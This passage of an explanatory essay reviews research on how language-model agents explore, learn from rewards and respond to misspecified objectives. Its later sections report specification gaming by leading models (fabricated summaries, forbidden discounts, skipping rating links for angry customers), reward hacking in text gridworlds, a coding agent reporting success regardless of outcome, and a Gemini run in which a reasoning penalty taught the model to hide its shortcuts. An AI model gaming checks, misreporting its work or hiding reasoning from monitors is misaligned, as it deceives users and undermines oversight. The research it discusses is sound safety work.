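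### Stating the right action and taking another

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied language models on bandits, contextual bandits and tic-tac-toe and found three common faults. One was greediness, as in the example with two arms. Another was frequency bias, a tendency to repeat the action that appears most often in the prompt, regardless of its reward. The third was a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model fails to act on knowledge it has; for example, its reasoning may identify the right action before it takes a different one.

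The knowing-doing gap is a problem for the view that an instruction is enough, because that view depends on models acting well when they know what to do. Schmied and colleagues reduced the gap by training the models with RL on their own written reasoning, which also made them explore more, but this training required a reward.

### Whether the old failures still matter

The button test used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so its result may not hold for current models. GPT-6 Astra probably could not have done as well as it did in ARC-AGI-3, where neither the rules nor the goal are stated, if it had settled on its first promising action. Developers have also trained recent models with RL on many multi-step tasks, which is broadly the remedy that Schmied and colleagues tested.

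However, ARC-AGI-3 mostly tests a different kind of exploration. In its games, one failed prediction can refute a guess about the rules. If one bandit arm gives a reward half the time and another slightly more often, it takes many pulls to tell which is better. Success in the games is therefore strong evidence that current models look for information on purpose, but weaker evidence that they handle noisy results well.

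A coding agent may not need to handle noise through its own reasoning. It can leave that to a program, as Gemini 3 Pro did with its planners for random grids, and a standard bandit algorithm takes only a few lines of code. The important skill for such an agent would be recognising when a problem calls for such an algorithm.

### Posterior sampling with language models

Arumugam and Griffiths have a language model explicitly carry out the steps of posterior sampling, an RL method from 2000, rather than rely on it to explore by itself. A posterior is a probability distribution over what the environment might be like, given the evidence so far. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one possible environment from the posterior and acts as if it were the real one. It updates the posterior when the episode ends. In a bandit, this method is the same as Thompson sampling.

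It would rescue the agent that got stuck on arm A. Suppose that the agent at first considers every payoff probability between 0 and 1 equally likely for both arms. After A has paid once and B has failed once, the densities are 2*a* for A's probability and 2(1 − *b*) for B's. The chance that a value drawn for B is higher than a value drawn for A is

$$\int_0^1 2a\,(1-a)^2\,da=\frac{1}{6}$$

The agent therefore tries B on its next pull with probability 1/6, while the greedy agent never tries it again. As evidence accumulates, the draws cluster around the true values and the agent pulls worse arms less often.

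In the version with language models, the posterior is a text that describes what the agent knows and how uncertain it is. One model reads this text and writes a plausible hypothesis. Another chooses actions that would be best if the hypothesis were true, and a third revises the text after the episode. In Wordle, for example, the text might record that the word contains an R but doesn't start with one. The hypothesis is then a possible answer, which the agent guesses. None of the prompts encouraged the models to explore.

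On five buttons with the same probabilities as in the 2024 test, this agent had lower regret over 100 presses than ordinary Thompson sampling, but only at the right temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At lower temperatures, the hypotheses too often favoured whichever button had produced the most reward so far, and the agent became nearly greedy again. A language model can evidently describe uncertainty correctly and still fail to sample from it randomly.

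RiverSwim is harder because it requires persistence. The agent can collect a reward of 0.005 by staying at the left end of a river or 1 by reaching the right end, but a stroke against the current succeeds only 35% of the time. The researchers shortened the river to three positions to save money. With GPT-4o in all three roles, the posterior-sampling agent couldn't keep its description of the river up to date. With o1-mini, an early reasoning model, the agent did about as well as the classic algorithm. A Reflexion agent, which learns from written notes on its failures, stopped trying to swim upstream and collected the 0.005 reward instead. On a longer river, the posterior-sampling agent again had trouble planning.

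The agent also did better than other language agents at Wordle and at guessing the code of a three-digit lock. In Wordle, it used GPT-4o, and the best other agent did not do significantly better even when it used DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

In a customer service task, the agent started from GPT-4o's list of possible causes of a customer's problem, which sometimes left out the real one. Posterior sampling can't recover from this omission, because it only tries possibilities that the posterior includes. When the researchers made sure that the list contained the real cause, without marking it as correct, the agent did far better than competing methods. Exploration is thus limited to the possibilities a model generates, much as value estimates can only be used to choose among actions that have been proposed.

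Arumugam and Griffiths's agent does not use RL's usual calculations, but it still observes a reward in every task. It tries to learn, among other things, how the environment determines that reward.

### Learning from rewards in the prompt

A simpler method is to show a model its previous attempts and their scores. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) add each response and its score, labelled "Reward", to the next prompt. In one version, the prompt alternates between asking for a response different from all earlier ones and asking for the best response the model can produce from what has worked. In another, the model chooses between exploring and improving. The model's weights stay fixed in both versions.

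They tested this on the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems within 50 attempts when the prompts alternated, and 84% when it chose for itself. Independent attempts solved 49%, and Reflexion solved 44%. GPT-4.1 also produced the rewards, without being given the correct answers, by rating each step from 0 to 3 according to how likely it was to lead to 24.

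A problem counts toward the 90% if at least one of its 50 attempts was right. The comparison with independent attempts is fair because they were scored the same way. However, a user would still have to find the right attempt, which is trivial for arithmetic but could be difficult for a travel plan.

In ScienceWorld, GPT-4.1 mini eventually did about 20% better with this method than with the alternatives. The rewards came from the environment, which is closer to RL in the usual sense, and were given for completing subgoals that a person had defined.

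Song and colleagues tested whether the models needed the scores or could improve just by seeing their old attempts. Performance fell when they set all rewards to 0, and also when they kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. Their most convincing test used papers published after the model's training data ended. The model had to write each paper's abstract, and its reward measured how much of the real text it reproduced. Its score was still rising after 200 attempts, while independent attempts and Reflexion soon stopped improving. The model couldn't have remembered these abstracts, so the additional information must have come through the reward.

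These results make the older bandit failures look less fundamental. A model can learn from numerical rewards, at least when it sees the whole record and each number is a fairly reliable judgement of one attempt. The experiments provide weaker evidence about noisy rewards, which caused the failures with the buttons.

### Training on the reward of a whole episode

Learning in the prompt ends when the prompt is full, whereas training can make a change permanent. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025), in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, adapted GRPO, a popular RL method for language models, to tasks with many steps. Their version, MS-GRPO, plays a group of episodes from the same starting position and compares their total rewards *C*:

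$$A_j=\frac{C_j-\text{mean}(C)}{\text{std}(C)}$$

Training makes every action in an episode more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose one episode in four reaches the goal and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A* is 1.73 for every action in the successful episode, including any detours, and −0.58 for every action in the failed episodes, including sensible ones. Training can separate useful actions from useless ones only by averaging over many episodes.

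Dilkes and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on FrozenLake without slippery ice. Its average reward rose from −0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.38 for a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family without this training. The starting reward could be negative only because each invalid action subtracted 0.5, so some of the improvement came from learning to answer in the right form. Training on FrozenLake didn't make the model better at Snake.

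Training on Snake itself was unreliable. The average score over eight runs rose from −2.61 to −1.49, and the best run reached 0.45. A small network trained with DQN, an RL method from 2013, scored 4.58. The researchers suspect the language model explored too little. Its training varied the words it wrote, but different words often lead to the same move.

The researchers then changed the game so that eating an apple lost the player a point, and told the model in the prompt that the apples were poisonous. The trained model that was best at Snake did considerably worse than the untrained model. The average over all eight runs fell only slightly, so the effect may not be typical. But it suggests that training on a reward can weaken a model's ability to follow a changed instruction, and that ability was one of the main reasons for using a language model.

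MS-GRPO relies on a hand-written reward more than any other method in this comparison. Its reward gave points for apples and goals, and penalized invalid moves, long answers and badly formatted text.

### Copying an optimal policy

*Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026) trains models on examples of optimal decisions instead of by trial and error. In the main task, an agent with ten energy levels decides at each step whether to charge or to work. Working earns a reward proportional to the stored energy but may use some of it up, so a good agent charges early and works later. Tasks differ in how reliably these actions change the energy level.

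The researchers calculated the best policy for each task by backward induction, which finds the best action for the last step, then for the step before it, and so on back to the first. They recorded this policy in up to 3,200 tasks and trained a language model to predict the recordings. On a new task, the model saw two example episodes and then chose the actions. The table shows how far its reward fell short of the best possible reward.

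| Steps per episode | Random actions | Model with examples only | Model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.6% | 15.9% | 3% |
| 10 | 49.6% | 31.1% | 15% |
| 15 | 46.4% | 43.2% | 15% |

At 15 steps, the model without this training did barely better than chance, even with two perfect examples in its prompt. Training cut the shortfall by about two thirds.

The training objective contains no reward function, because the model is trained only to predict text. But the training examples came from backward induction, which needs the exact reward function and the probability of every transition. The new tasks also depend on this information, because their two examples came from an optimal policy. When the examples showed random play instead, the trained model's shortfall at five steps rose from 3% to about 20%. The method may be useful where experts have left good records, as in medicine,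 but it is poor evidence that a model can find out what works in a situation nobody has solved.

### Learning from the results of untried actions

An agent can also learn from the results of its actions without receiving a score. For example, if it enters an invalid date on a travel site, it can learn from the error message. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such results in place of a reward. The method starts with recordings of an expert. At each point in a recording, the model proposes several actions the expert didn't take, and the researchers carry them out and save the results.

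They tried two ways of using these results. In one, the model first learns to predict the result of each action and afterwards learns to imitate the expert. In the other, it compares the results of its own actions with the result of the expert's and writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better. It then trains on the explanation together with the expert's action. These are the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B in five of the eight environments, in percent:

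| Environment | Imitation only | With predictions | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (science tasks) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat imitation in all eight environments with each of three small models. They also needed fewer expert recordings. In WebShop, an eighth of the recordings was enough to beat imitation of the full set.

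A further comparison suggests that the improvement came from seeing the results of actions. In this comparison, the model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to. Training on these reasons lowered success in WebShop from 47.3% to 25.0%, perhaps because the model had invented some of them. This supports the idea that models often act badly because they don't know what their actions do, and it shows that they can learn this without a reward.

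The methods still need a source of goals. Learning to predict an error message doesn't teach a model to avoid it, and the preference for one action over another comes entirely from the expert. In three environments, adding RL with the environments' own rewards raised success further, and models trained on their own experience before RL stayed ahead of those trained only to imitate. Learning from results seems to prepare models well for learning from rewards, but rewards still helped where they were available.

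### The same credit for every answer

In the 1920s and 1930s, psychologists found that rats that had wandered through a maze without food learned the route unusually fast once food appeared. Edward Tolman called this latent learning. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in language models in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*. They trained models with GRPO, first giving every response an advantage of 1, whether it was right or wrong, and then switching to normal rewards.

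Six models improved in mathematics even without rewards. Llama-3.1-8B's average on six tests rose from 9.4% to 22.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 49.0% to 52.0%. After the rewarded phase, the models averaged 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than models trained with rewards throughout. On tasks operating a phone or computer, a model with 3 billion parameters improved a lot from the unrewarded phase, while results for one with 7 billion were mixed.

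The differences at the end are small, and the scores are the best ones from each training run, which makes small differences hard to trust. There is also a theoretical puzzle. Training pushes up the probability of each sampled response *y* in proportion to its advantage. If the advantage is always 1 and the responses come from the current policy, the average push is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=0$$

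because the probabilities always add up to 1. The pushes cancel out on average, so any change must come from chance in the sampling or from details of the algorithm, such as its reuse of responses after the policy has moved. Such drift tends to concentrate probability on answers that were already common. That would help a model that usually knows the answer but gives it inconsistently, which may be why Llama-3.1-8B jumped from 23.0% to 64.4% on simple word problems.

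Xiong, Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that performance can't fall in this phase. The proof assumes that the current policy has already moved away from the reference model toward better words. At the start of training, the two are identical and the formula in the proof leaves the policy unchanged, so the proof doesn't explain how the improvement begins.

The comparison with rats is also misleading because the rats saw the maze, and what they saw was useful later. In the unrewarded phase, the models trained only on their own responses and received no information about the consequences of those responses. The study may show that models can become more consistent without a reward, but it isn't evidence that they can learn about an environment without one.

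### Exploring before there is a task

The agent in *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what the rats did. It visits a website before anyone has given it a task. It reads pages, decides what is worth recording and writes a guide to the site. When questions arrive later, the guide goes into the prompt. The agent gets no reward while it explores, and its weights don't change.

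The training that produced this behaviour did use a reward. For each guide *G*, it was

$$R(G)=\text{success rate with } G-\text{success rate without it}$$

The researchers measured success on 600 questions about 20 websites, all with known answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote several guides to each site, and the model being trained learned to imitate the process that produced the most useful guide. In two more rounds, the trained model wrote its own guides and trained on the best of them. This is a simple form of RL in which a reward selects the examples to imitate.

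On other websites, the trained Qwen3-30B answered 40.9% of the questions in the WebWalker benchmark with its own guides, compared with 22.0% without a guide. Before training, the same model explored and wrote guides by following a detailed prompt, and with those guides it answered only 19.5%, slightly less than with no guide. Guides by its teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the rate to 29.9%, which is still lower than with the trained model's own guides.

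Guides written by one model also helped other models. Qwen3-14B gained about 18 percentage points and Kimi-K2-Turbo gained about 21. The training therefore probably did not just teach one model to write notes that only it could understand.

The guides also reduced the average number of steps per question on WebWalker sites from 24.3 to 20.1. Gemini's explorations during training took about 375 steps each. At that rate, a guide would have to be used for about 90 questions to save as many steps as the exploration took. Because the guides also raised the success rate, making one would be worthwhile sooner than that.

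Before the agent started on a new site, a program grouped the pages and ranked them by how many links they had, so a human-written formula partly determined where the agent looked.

The guide experiment is the strongest of the three results on learning without an external reward, but it also depended most on a reward. Early experience took its preferences from an expert, and giving every answer equal credit seems to have made the model more consistent without adding knowledge. In the guide experiment, the model learned from the reward what is worth finding out, but for one kind of use, since the training and test questions were all about facts on websites. A warehouse robot would need to record different things, and these results don't show whether the trained model would notice a lift that sticks.

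## What goes wrong when the objective is badly stated

An agent that explores well is also more likely to find a flaw in its objective. A reward for riding towards a goal once led an agent to ride a simulated bicycle in circles. Many people hope that a language model would not make this mistake because it understands what the designer meant. If they are right, an instruction is a safer and easier way to state a goal than a formula, but if they are wrong, it may only make the same mistakes harder to notice.

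### Proxy reward and true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) distinguish the proxy reward, which the agent trains on, from the true reward, which measures what the designer wants and which the agent never receives. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks, used them to train RL agents with networks of different sizes, and scored the agents on the true reward.

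In the traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward favours short average commutes, while one of the proxies favours a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge the car, which slowed the other cars slightly, but larger networks stopped it on the ramp and left it there.

A made-up example shows why keeping a car off the highway can be rewarded when the objective is average speed. Suppose twenty cars are driving along a kilometre of highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 drive at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stays on the ramp for 1,000 seconds, the other twenty can drive at 22 metres per second. The average speed rises from 20 to about 21, but the average travel time rises from 50 to 91 seconds. A stationary car lowers the average speed by the same amount however long it waits, but its travel time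 keeps growing.

In the pandemic task, the proxy covered public health and the economy but left out political consequences. The larger network tightened restrictions before hospitals showed signs of an outbreak. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but a real government might face unrest if it restricted people's lives for no visible reason.

In the insulin task, the proxy was a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and the true reward was the expected cost to the patient. Larger networks reduced the risk but gave more insulin, and the total cost went up. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. They chose cost as the true reward with a poorer patient in mind, but a richer patient might prefer the proxy, so which reward is "true" depends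 on whose preferences count.

Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the reward dropped suddenly as the networks grew. The others did little harm. In the Atari game Riverraid, for example, agents that were better at surviving without shooting also scored more points. But a designer can't easily tell in advance whether a proxy will do harm, because the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the tasks, including ones in which the agents exploited the difference.

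### The reward behind PromptPO's results

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill tested PromptPO on versions of the insulin, pandemic and traffic tasks, where it did at least as well as PPO. They write that they used the "reward function from Pan et al.", but each task has at least two reward functions, and they don't specify which they used. They describe the aim of the pandemic task as balancing economic and health outcomes. This fits the proxy reward, which leaves out political cost, but a one-line description isn't firm evidence that they used it.

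In the traffic task, as in PromptPO's other tasks, the researchers used the same function to state the goal, select the best programs and calculate the final score. They report no second measure, so the results show that PromptPO is good at raising a given number, which is what they set out to test. If that number was the average speed, PromptPO could have achieved its higher return in the traffic task by leaving a car stranded on the ramp.

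A better optimiser can't repair such a mistake. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains this by splitting the reward for a response *z* to a prompt *x* into two parts:

$$r(x,z)=\alpha\,q(x,z)+(1-\alpha)\,s(x,z)$$

Here *q* is how acceptable the response really is, *s* is a feature that the reward favours for no good reason, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.8, so the reward is mostly right. An ordinary improvement raises *q*, and *r* rises with it. But if the agent finds an unusual option that lowers *q* by 1 and raises *s* by 5, the reward changes by −0.8 + 0.2 × 5 = +0.2, so the agent chooses that option.

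A weak optimiser may never find that option, so its behaviour looks acceptable. A stronger one searches more widely and finds it, which is probably what happened when Pan and colleagues used larger networks. PromptPO also keeps whichever candidate has the highest *r*. The language model might infer from the reward code that something is missing, since it can interpret variable names and has background information about the purpose of highways. But it is prompted to maximise expected reward, so acting on that inference would go against its instructions.

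### What a model can infer from a goal

A formula contains only the quantities that someone wrote into it. An instruction such as "get everyone home quickly" relies on the reader to fill in what it leaves unstated. A language model has read about traffic jams and commuters, so it would probably conclude that nobody wants a car to wait on the ramp forever. For such a reader, the instruction rules out more unwanted outcomes than the formula does, even though it is shorter.

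In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grids built in 2017 to expose unsafe behaviour in RL agents, into text. In one grid, Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a small track. The agent earns the proxy reward by stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can also collect reward without completing laps, by stepping back and forth over a single arrow. Most of the prompts stated no goal and contained only the grid, the agent's identity and recent steps, and the available actions.

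| Agent in Boat Race | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, no goal stated | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no goal stated | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, trained on the proxy | about 22 | about 0 |

The thinking model worked out from the layout that it should go around the track, and came close to the best possible true reward. The models trained with RL ended up moving back and forth over one arrow and completed no laps, yet their proxy reward was almost as high as the thinking model's.

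The instruct model did much better when told to complete laps, but it still got less than half the true reward that the thinking model got without the instruction. Evidently, how well a model reasons about its situation matters at least as much as whether someone states the goal.

This is the closest the published experiments come to comparing a sentence with a formula on the same task, but the comparison isn't clean because the model given the sentence was far larger than the ones trained on the formula. A proper test would give one model the sentence and train a copy of it on the proxy. The traffic task would suit this test well because it already has a proxy that fails and a true reward for scoring both agents.

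Other grids give less reason for confidence. In Absent Supervisor, the short route crosses a square that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the agent should avoid the square either way. All four language models that Çağatan and Zhao tested took the short route regardless. GPT-5-mini, for example, scored 28.1 on the proxy reward and 13.4 on the true reward. The researchers count this as exploiting the objective, but no prompt mentioned a rule against crossing the square, so the models may not have known about one.

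A model can also behave well by accident. In a grid with a tile that can shut the agent down, the thinking model scored well because it didn't try to avoid the tile. Its reasoning shows that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect, so the score isn't evidence that it had inferred a duty to accept being switched off.

### Instructed agents that met the letter of the task

An instruction can also be ambiguous, and the person who writes it rarely sees all the ways to read it. Although an instruction has no score to exploit, a model may still try to pass a check it assumes exists instead of following the instruction, because developers have trained most current models on automatically graded tasks.

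Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested this in eight settings. They counted an action as specification gaming if it scored well on some evaluation and the model's developers or users didn't intend it. Only some of the settings involved code:

- In a data-entry task, one of the files with instructions was empty. The prompt mentioned that a program would loosely check whether every task had an answer in the right format. Some models invented a summary of an article that didn't exist.
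- In a sales task, the valid orders were too few to meet the model's quota. A model could reach it by recording an order with a forbidden discount or a sale that belonged to a colleague.
- In a customer service task, the model had to end each conversation by sharing a link where the customer could rate it. Some models left out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones.

Every leading model in the study did such things in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate and the two Claude models had the lowest. The customer service result is the most relevant to instructions. The prompt asked for the link in every conversation and attached no reward to a good rating, so the models seem to have supplied the objective of getting good ratings themselves.

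To find out where the tendency comes from, the researchers compared four open models before and after RL training on reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. Averaged across models, it roughly quadrupled in the coding tasks and rose by 43% in the others. The training data included mathematics and code with automatic checks, so the increase fits the idea that models learn to satisfy checks and carry the habit to other tasks.

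The smallest increase came from Olmo 3, whose starting version had already learned to imitate the reasoning of two RL-trained models. This suggests a model may learn some of this behavior through imitation, without receiving a reward itself. But part of the overall rise may only reflect greater skill, because before RL the models more often got stuck in complicated tasks like data entry and so couldn't cheat at them.

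Clearer instructions helped where the prompt's author foresaw the problem. When the data-entry prompt added that the model should skip any task it couldn't solve, the rate fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for all the other models. In the sales task, telling the models not to record invalid sales brought the rate close to zero. But in the coding tasks, where one of the tests expected a wrong answer, telling the models not to write code for specific test cases made only a small difference. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that they could name each exploit because they had designed it, which a real user usually can't do.

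The newest models in this study are about a year old, so the rates may be lower today. But the study covers short tasks. Longer ones give an agent more chances to be wrong without noticing, as *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) found when a coding agent worked on tasks in business software. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had done the task correctly. In one case it decided, without any evidence, that damaged circuit boards had to go in the fridge. The software rejected badly formed requests but not bad decisions, so the agent could mistake code that ran without errors for success.

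An agent can also go wrong without exploiting a test. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that can't observe whether their choices are right. Its remedy is to have the agent list its choices and reasons without judging them, then compare each choice with the task description. This could catch a choice that contradicts the description, but it is less clear how it would help when the description doesn't cover the choice. For example, a sentence about insulin might not mention money.

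### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Even when the user writes no reward, the developer has usually written several, and an error in one of them can affect everything the model does later. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe such an error at Google in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but of the shortcuts it took, the share it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

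Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. The 61% refers to how often the reasoning contained words associated with shortcuts. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent, and the number of silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled.

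Google wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts (the true reward), but the penalty was based on how often the model mentioned them (the proxy). The model could avoid the penalty by solving the problem without a shortcut or, more easily, by not mentioning the shortcut it took. In a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was not exposed to the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

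Anyone judging the run by the model's reasoning would have seen an improvement. Google therefore cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The accident shows that someone who gives a model only a sentence of instruction, with no reward for their own task, can still be affected by a badly specified reward used to train the model. It is also relevant to the view that feedback-trained models already contain a usable reward, because a score computed from this model's probabilities would presumably have favoured silence.

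### Goals that no reward on single steps can express

Some goals are easy to state in words but impossible to write as a standard reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) for rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. In their simplest example, an agent in a grid should always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions will do. No reward of this kind makes those four policies better than all the others.

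A smaller case, similar to one of theirs, shows why. An agent moves back and forth between two rooms. Each room has a red button and a blue one, and the agent has to choose one button for each room. The goal is to use a different colour in each. The buttons don't affect where the agent goes, so its return is the sum of what it earns in the two rooms. If V(red, blue) is the return for pressing red in the first room and blue in the second, then

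$$V(\text{red},\text{blue})+V(\text{blue},\text{red})=V(\text{red},\text{red})+V(\text{blue},\text{blue})$$

because each side contains the earnings from all four buttons once. Suppose both policies on the left are optimal, each with a return of *M*. The right side must then also add up to 2*M*. Neither policy there can earn more than *M*, so both must earn exactly *M*. Any reward that makes the two correct policies optimal therefore makes the two wrong ones optimal as well.

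Such goals don't seem to be rare. Abel and colleagues generated random goals in small environments, each goal being a set of acceptable policies, and nearly always found some that no reward could express. More goals were expressible when the acceptable policies only had to be better than the rest, not also equally good. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. When an agent moves between two environments, they show, a goal may be expressible in each separately even though no single reward expresses it in both. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) identifies when a reward can express three other kinds of goal, including those that balance several objectives and those that involve attitudes to risk.

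The proof shows that a reward on single steps can be too narrow, but it doesn't show that a sentence can express a goal that no formula can. Supporters of instructions can cite the result, since "press a different colour in each room" states the goal completely. But if the state records which button the agent pressed last, a designer can reward it for pressing the other colour in the next room. A program that checks the whole episode could also score the policy correctly. A language model given the sentence needs the same record, in its prompt or its notes, to know which button it pressed before.

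### Where a number or a constraint is still needed

Verbal instructions are least useful when two measured quantities conflict. "Keep me healthy, but I can't afford much" includes a diabetic patient's concern about cost, which Pan and colleagues' proxy left out, but it doesn't specify whether avoiding one emergency visit is worth 5,000 more units of insulin. At their prices it isn't, because the insulin costs $1,600 and the visit $1,350. A patient who dreads hospitals might still prefer the insulin, so somebody has to tell the agent how much insulin an avoided visit is worth.

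A hard safety limit needs a constraint, because neither a written instruction nor a penalty is quite enough to enforce it. Suppose a robot arm gains 2 points by moving fast near a person, with a 1% chance of a collision that loses it 100 points. The expected loss is 1 point, less than the gain, so an agent that maximises its reward moves fast. A cap on the arm's speed would prevent this whatever the agent calculates. Constraints also work for agents given written instructions. In the sales task, the recording tool accepted orders with forbidden discounts. If it had rejected them, no model could have used that exploit, including those that ignored the instruction.

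Precise control also needs a numerical score, because an instruction like "hop forward smoothly" is clear but can't help a program choose between two slightly different torques at a robot's knee. Most of the coding agents that succeeded with the hopper and the two-legged walker chose their settings by comparing returns, which requires a score.

Unattended training needs a numerical score because nobody can watch thousands of episodes. When Çağatan and Zhao trained small models to cross an island, the reward levelled off at a poor value. The researchers then looked at individual episodes and found the models walking into the water, which ended the episode early and avoided the penalty for each further step. The reward matched the goal in this case, and its low value was the first sign of trouble. Automatic warnings that don't use the true reward are less dependable. Pan and colleagues tried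 to detect bad policies by measuring how far their actions differed from a trusted policy's, but each detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

Finally, somebody has to score the result with a measure that doesn't depend on the agent's own report of what it did. In the business software, the agent's errors came to light only when a separate program checked the outcome. Scoring PromptPO's finished traffic programs on average commute time would show whether any of them had left a car on the ramp.
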